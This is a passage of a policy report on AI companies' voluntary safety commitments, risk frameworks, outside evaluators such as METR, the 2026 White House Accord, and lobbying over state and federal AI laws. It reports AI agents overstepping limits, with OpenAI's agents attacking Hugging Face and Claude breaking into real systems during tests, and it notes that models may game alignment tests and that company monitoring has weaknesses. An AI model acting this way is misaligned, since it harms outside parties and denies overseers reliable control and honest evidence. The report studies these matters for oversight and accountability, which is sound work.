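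Employees can also damage a company's reputation. Before Anthropic's listing, one of its researchers resigned and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and pointed to its dangerous-capability tests and its policy on when to slow down. The resignation forced the company to defend its practices in public, but nothing in that reply suggests that the company changed them.

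Amodei acknowledges that leading the field makes a company's example more influential but also speeds up everyone else. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also admits that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he now wants Congress to make several of these practices compulsory. Pressure from recruits may also weaken if AI takes over more of the research and companies need fewer researchers.

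### Investors

Investors could demand caution, since a disaster might destroy the company they own. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns them in unusually strong terms of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

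A prospectus is meant to tell investors what they could lose. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues for a second document that covers them. The distinction matters because shareholders are in effect judgment-proof as well. Someone with $1 million in Anthropic shares can lose at most $1 million, whether an accident does $1 trillion or $10 trillion in damage, but their gains have no such limit.

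A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market has more reason than a specialist AI investor to want every developer to slow down, because if an AI accident hurts banks, airlines and hospitals, the fund loses money on those shares too. It also gains little when one developer takes customers from another, because it owns shares in both.

But such a fund couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. These arrangements help management stay cautious when shareholders are impatient, but they would also make it harder for worried shareholders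 to restrain a reckless management.

About a month after the filing, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed its next training run, so the prospect of a listing didn't rule out some restraint. That restraint may be limited. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but that it thinks pacing requires the whole industry to act together, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

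## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Developers can publicly promise to take precautions that neither customers nor courts demand. They have made several such promises to governments since 2023, and some are now old enough to check. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, so a company that breaks one mainly risks embarrassment.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models with simulated attacks, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws.

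*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Nvidia got 50% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%, but it hides large differences between promises:

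| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks by simulated attack | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

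Companies did best on promises that also help sell the product, such as describing what a model can do. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Someone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could remove its safeguards and use it against anyone, so much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

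A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

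The researchers blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House worded them vaguely, asked the same things of very different businesses and created no way to check what those businesses did.

### From Seoul to the Safety Index

Governments asked for more definite commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds the companies themselves had set.

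By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI were among those that had not. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google had a framework, but in March 2025 it made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

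A promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder for outsiders to check than a promise to publish a document, because each company chooses its own thresholds and runs most of the tests.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades a wider range of conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts assessed eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company received better than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

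These grades depend on the experts' judgment, and the organization that commissioned them has a cause to promote. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also led in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a different method. The weak marks for existential safety matter most here, because loss of control is one of the main dangers developers cite when they ask for regulation.

### How a safety framework works

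In a safety framework, a developer picks the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold for each ability, decides which safeguards a model above the threshold needs, and states what it will do if those safeguards aren't ready. Much of the framework's force depends on that last step, because a company that promises only to "consider further measures" can carry on as before.

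Frameworks have sometimes led developers to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies still released their products, so these cases show that a framework can lead a company to spend money on safety, but not that it can lead a company to give up a release.

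### What competition did to the frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to cover cases where another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". In such cases, it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

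Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how easily criminals switch models. Suppose they try to misuse each of three developers' models 100 times, and the models' safeguards block 99, 95 and 60 of the attempts. In total, 46 attempts succeed. If the two stricter developers weaken their safeguards to block only 61 attempts each, 118 succeed.

But if criminals already take all 300 attempts to the weakest model, 120 succeed whatever the stricter developers do. OpenAI's conditions would permit an adjustment only in this second case. However, OpenAI itself decides which case it is in, at a time when weaker safeguards would save it money.

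Anthropic's change went further. When it announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The third version, published in February 2026, "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his criticisms.

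Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that such commitments didn't make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular risk reports. In October, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

Calvin also criticized Anthropic for writing a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. This omission is serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei again cited flexibility in defending the document, and answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying Mythos.

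The race models would predict both revisions, since a developer that has promised to stop even if its rivals don't has more to lose by keeping that promise as the prize gets closer. In 2023 Anthropic's models were far from the danger level, so it had very little to lose by making the promise. By 2026, keeping it might have meant losing its place at the frontier.

One argument for the rewrite is that if Anthropic would never have stopped alone, the old pledge misled people who relied on it, and dropping it openly was more honest. The risk reports also give outsiders detailed claims to examine. But the old pledge gave employees and journalists a clear standard to hold the company to. The new policy leaves more to executives' judgment, so fewer actions would clearly violate it.

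### What outsiders found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy in August 2026. The *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's case about misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without the company having detected it.

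According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left this out.

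METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording after hearing Anthropic's comments.

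The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

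This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but worrying about later ones. As its models improve, a company can keep relying on good safeguards, but it will find it harder to argue that a model isn't capable enough to do much harm.

METR had also criticized an earlier Anthropic report, which claimed in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic then agreed to revise its public text. The reviews therefore had some effect, although METR could not compel Anthropic to act.

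### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement that gives METR staff employee-like access to the company. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine that information and tell the public what they conclude.

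Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results came on November 5. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a subject on which the public had relied on developers' own accounts more than on any other. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports the main finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The company is unlikely to have chosen that headline less than two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown.

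In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed its threshold for this risk since its previous report, which illustrates how much a framework leaves to the company's discretion.

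Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal which kinds of evidence were missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

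Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence secret is good if publishing a research method would help a rival go faster. But the secrecy also means that embedded evaluators don't remove the need for trust, because the public now has to trust METR's reading of the evidence instead of Anthropic's.

Outside scrutiny has also helped Anthropic find its own mistakes. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, staff found a fourth break-in, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They noticed the set because they were assembling transcripts for METR to review. METR wasn't yet embedded and didn't spot the break-in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million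 transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Testing at other companies has been useful too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside those companies. In October, METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

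Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research center as some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

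The point about numbers is hard to dispute. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees in July, going by the LinkedIn count of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, or roughly 900 for each evaluator. The social ties are harder to address, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked or studied with the people who build them. A government inspector with the same expertise might have similar ties, but Anthropic couldn't withdraw the inspector's access.

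Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on them. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the established rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop them if the evidence stays secret.

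### The White House Accord

The Trump administration made outside evaluation an industry-wide promise on September 29, 2026. The president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways |
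| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Check independently whether the controls work |
| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes problems |

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer is meant to catch what the one below it missed. If the first three layers each independently miss a tenth of serious problems, only one problem in a thousand gets past all three. But if the internal team and the auditor both rely on the same faulty monitoring data, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the extra layers will add much less protection.

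Layers also fail when executives ignore warnings. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer could help here, because the internal team would report to directors as well as to the executives it was warning about.

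The first version of the accord had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial site, adds that a roadmap for technical controls on dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons is due by the same date, and minimum internal controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

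A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

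The signatories left open whether the measures should later become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord fixes some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It covers fewer and more similar companies, assigns someone to check their controls, and now has dates. By mid-January anyone will be able to ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor. But under the four layers, auditors report their findings to the board and the company doesn't have to publish them, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what the auditors found.

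### Audits without a speed limit

Even if all six companies keep every promise in the accord, they can still develop AI as fast as they like. Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from speeding up.

Audits could lower the danger in another way, by making companies do more safety work at the same speed. Gan assumes that half of what companies learn about safety comes without any dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share they spend on safety research. The rate of learning, compared with the rate at the model's usual 5% share, is therefore

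0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would learn 1.62 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. This large gain, achieved without any delay, is the best argument for the accord. But the model's common rule, which slows every company and leaves the safety share at 5%, lowers the risk to 6%.

Even the drop to 53.6% may be optimistic, because it would require the companies to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety research, and the accord doesn't set an amount. An auditor who checks whether existing controls work might find nothing wrong at a company that devotes 5%. On the other hand, the model leaves out direct benefits of audits, such as catching an agent before it breaks into someone else's computers.

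Audits might also make a later limit on the speed of AI development easier to enforce, since auditors who already know each company's systems could check that nobody was secretly breaking it.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned the public against chemical companies. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its principles and codes of practice, but they reported on their own progress, no outsider verified it, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

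King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the program with similar companies outside it. They found no evidence that members cleaned up faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. Companies with a poor record had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they most needed a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

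Later research also found that the program worsened pollution, but that it reduced accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Their second paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that the program had cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and gets into the news, while a steady leak mostly harms the neighbors. Voluntary rules may work best on dangers that companies already have some reason to prevent.

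The nuclear industry did better. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's (1994) history of INPO, takes its title from the operators' discovery that an accident at any plant could ruin them all by turning the public and regulators against nuclear power in general.

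Suppose an accident costs the plant's owner $2 billion and costs each of 50 other operators $200 million. Together the others lose $10 billion, five times as much as the owner, so they have good reason to pay for inspectors and insist that the owner listen to them.

INPO's inspectors regularly visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and grade it. The grades aren't public, but INPO has presented them at a meeting of the operators' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's own insurer also takes the grades into account. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

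Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years about poor management, with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its senior management, and the chief executive soon left. INPO's criticism was much more effective once the company had seen that the government would close a plant.

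### Which of those conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect each company | No | Yes | At a few companies; all six signatories have promised auditors |
| Failing an inspection has a cost | Hardly | Yes, with peers and the insurer | None under the accord |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
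| Members can share information without helping a rival | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| A regulator can shut down a dangerous operation | Partly | Yes | Not under a US law written for AI; in the EU, the Commission can withdraw a model |

AI companies have moved away from the Responsible Care model by allowing outside reviews. METR's reviews contain criticism that no company would have written about itself, and the accord could extend such scrutiny to the other signatories. This is real progress since 2023, when the White House commitments came with no way to check them.

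An accident at one AI developer can also hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, politicians talked about controlling the whole industry, including companies whose agents had done nothing similar. But an AI company can also profit from a rival's accident by winning its customers. Most of the nuclear operators couldn't, because they were local monopolies and households couldn't switch between them.

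The lack of competition also let nuclear operators tell each other freely about their mistakes. AI developers do compete, and Anthropic's redactions show that the facts that would best help outsiders judge the danger may also help a competitor catch up. An AI institute modeled on INPO could still share reports of accidents and near misses, which reveal less about how to build a better model, but it would find it much harder to share evidence about the pace of research.

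The nuclear industry's inspectors also had the backing of a government that could close a plant. An AI developer that ignores its evaluator today risks bad publicity and, if it breaks its published framework, a fine that is tiny compared with its revenue. Developers could write larger penalties into a contract. For example, each could deposit $5 billion and forfeit it if an agreed evaluator found a serious breach. Losing the deposit would be a heavier penalty than a state fine, but the companies would have to trust the evaluator, and a rule on development speed would raise the antitrust problem again.

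INPO also had the advantage that every American operator belonged to it, and nobody could quietly open a reactor outside the system. The accord covers five of the leading American developers and the main chip supplier, but none of the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

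## Self-interest as an explanation, and the lobbying record

A developer that can't rely on its rivals' promises has a good reason to want a law. But a law can also make the developer richer, and economists were using that motive to explain why companies ask for regulation long before there was an AI industry.

### How a rule can profit the firm it binds

George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give firms things they can't get by competing, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new entrants. A few firms each gain enough to hire lobbyists, while the losses are spread over so many customers that hardly any of them object. One of Stigler's examples is occupational licensing, which lets existing members of a trade keep newcomers out.

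A firm can profit even from a rule that costs it money, if the rule hurts its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year, however large the company is:

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost if every company must comply | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
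| $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

If each company earns 15 cents on every dollar of sales, the smallest one makes $15 million before the law and loses $5 million after it, so it closes. If all its customers move to the largest company, that company earns another $15 million, which is still less than the $20 million it spends on complying. The largest company benefits from the law only if it gains more than about $133 million of its rivals' sales, for instance because two small companies close.

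An exemption for small companies reverses the advantage, because only larger companies then bear the cost of complying. The three state acts exempt small companies from their heavier duties. Critics who suspect a company of using regulation against small rivals should therefore first check which companies its proposals exempt.

Large firms can also gain from rules they didn't seek. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that after Europe's data protection law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to smaller competitors. Who gains from a rule is therefore weak evidence of who wanted it, or why.

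Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how selfish and sincere supporters can back the same regulation. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could use the Baptists' respectable argument while taking the bootleggers' money. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen applied the terms to AI and described the chief executives as bootleggers. But Yandle's account doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol, and a single company can have both selfish and sincere reasons for supporting regulation.

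### Other ways to gain

A developer can gain more from preemption than from any burden a law places on its rivals. Following a single set of rules saves money, and a weak national law also removes stricter state laws and blocks new ones. Developers benefit from legal certainty too, because a company that knows what the law requires can plan its releases, reassure investors and tell a court that it did what the government asked.

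Developers may also gain publicity from their warnings, since calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The charge is plausible, but talking about human extinction is a risky way to sell shares because it also invites lawsuits, investigations and bans.

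A law that slows AI development could help whichever company is ahead. Suppose a rival is four months behind and the law makes everyone work at half speed. The rival now needs eight months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader sells the better product for twice as long. But the leader also waits longer for its own next model, so the net effect is uncertain.

### What each explanation predicts

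People who attribute the requests to self-interest often have two different strategies in mind. A company might want rules that barely affect it, or it might want costly rules that affect its rivals more. A company would ask for different laws under each strategy, and critics who accept either request as proof of selfishness leave no way to show that they are wrong.

| Part of the law | A company that wants a light burden | A company that wants to burden rivals | A company that fears the danger |
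|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | As few of its own models as possible | Small rivals as well as large ones | Anyone whose model is dangerous enough |
| Penalties | Low and capped | High fixed costs, with fines it can absorb | High enough to deter the richest companies |
| Power to block a model | None, or hard to use | Easy to use against newcomers | Quick to use against anyone |
| State laws | Replace them with a weak national law | Replace them with a national law that is costly for small rivals | Keep them until a stronger national law exists |

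Some conduct fits several columns. A low computing threshold would cover small rivals, but also small developers whose models are dangerous. Any of the three companies might prefer a single national law or warn the public about AI. The penalties and the power to block are more informative, because a company that proposes severe measures would be subject to them itself.

A company can also have mixed motives. Its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its lawyers fear an unpredictable government, and both may edit the same proposal. An executive who has spent years working on one set of safety practices will tend to think everyone should follow them.

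### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

The first good test came in Europe, where lawmakers were drafting binding rules before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022, OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system", a category that carries heavy duties under the EU's AI Act. *TIME* obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. Also in May, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

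OpenAI's argument was defensible, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use may deserve strict rules. The license Altman proposed was also for models well beyond GPT-3. Even so, OpenAI asked for less regulation where a binding law was close and for more where Congress had barely begun work on one, as one would expect from a company that wanted light regulation.

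OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act wasn't an attempt to burden small rivals, who were also lobbying against the rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both much smaller than OpenAI, had warned that strict rules would hold back European companies. The final Act kept the binding duties and put the heaviest ones on the most capable models.

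### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have constrained the developers much more than California's current laws do. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

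OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate these risks. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter of support, some against their employer's position.

Anthropic at first offered support only if the legislature amended the bill. It wanted lawmakers to drop a proposed new regulatory agency and to have the state penalize companies mainly after their carelessness had caused harm, rather than for inadequate plans beforehand. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

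Amodei gave his account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates in full. He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic wasn't yet large. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative versions, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to soften the other companies' opposition, but they still found the amended bill too strict, so Anthropic gave it cautious support and Amodei called the governor. He also says an investor made mafia-style threats against him to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

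He is an interested party, and the amendments did lighten the burden on Anthropic. But the companies' positions don't fit well with a plot to burden rivals. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly every startup. The largest companies fought the bill, though they should have welcomed it if they had expected it to entrench them. Anthropic, the only leading laboratory besides Musk's that came to support the bill, was smaller than most of its opponents.

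### What the surviving state laws cost their sponsors

A year later, California enacted SB 53, which left out SB 1047's audits, ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and large fines. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already accepted European or federal ones. Amodei says Anthropic wrote a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill, but that the sponsors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

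New York's RAISE Act was scaled back in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

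A company's praise for a bill after its sponsors have weakened it is poor evidence of how strict a law the company would accept. Anthropic's support for SB 53 before the governor signed it is better evidence, because most of the industry was still resisting. Amodei also argues that this modest law made stronger ones possible. He says that Anthropic later promoted stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped to pass the Illinois law, which requires audits. Those later bills matter more than the description of SB 53 as a first step, because a company that wanted the law to stay weak would have described it the same way.

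### The attempts to bar state laws

While the states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington repeatedly tried to stop them.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Congress left it out |
| December 11, 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | In force, but an order can't repeal a state law |
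| June 2026 | A House draft barring state rules on how companies develop models, for three years | Its sponsors introduced a bill in July |

The executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with federal policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An earlier draft, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, justified this by claiming that "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" had incited the laws in California and Colorado. But OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for preemption of state laws that March. If laws that burden AI companies are evidence of capture, removing them at the companies' request must be at least as suspicious.

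The House draft would replace state frontier laws with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors spoke of "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. States could also regulate how people use AI. The federal duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also quotes the conservative congressman Chip Roy calling preemption a "non-starter". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

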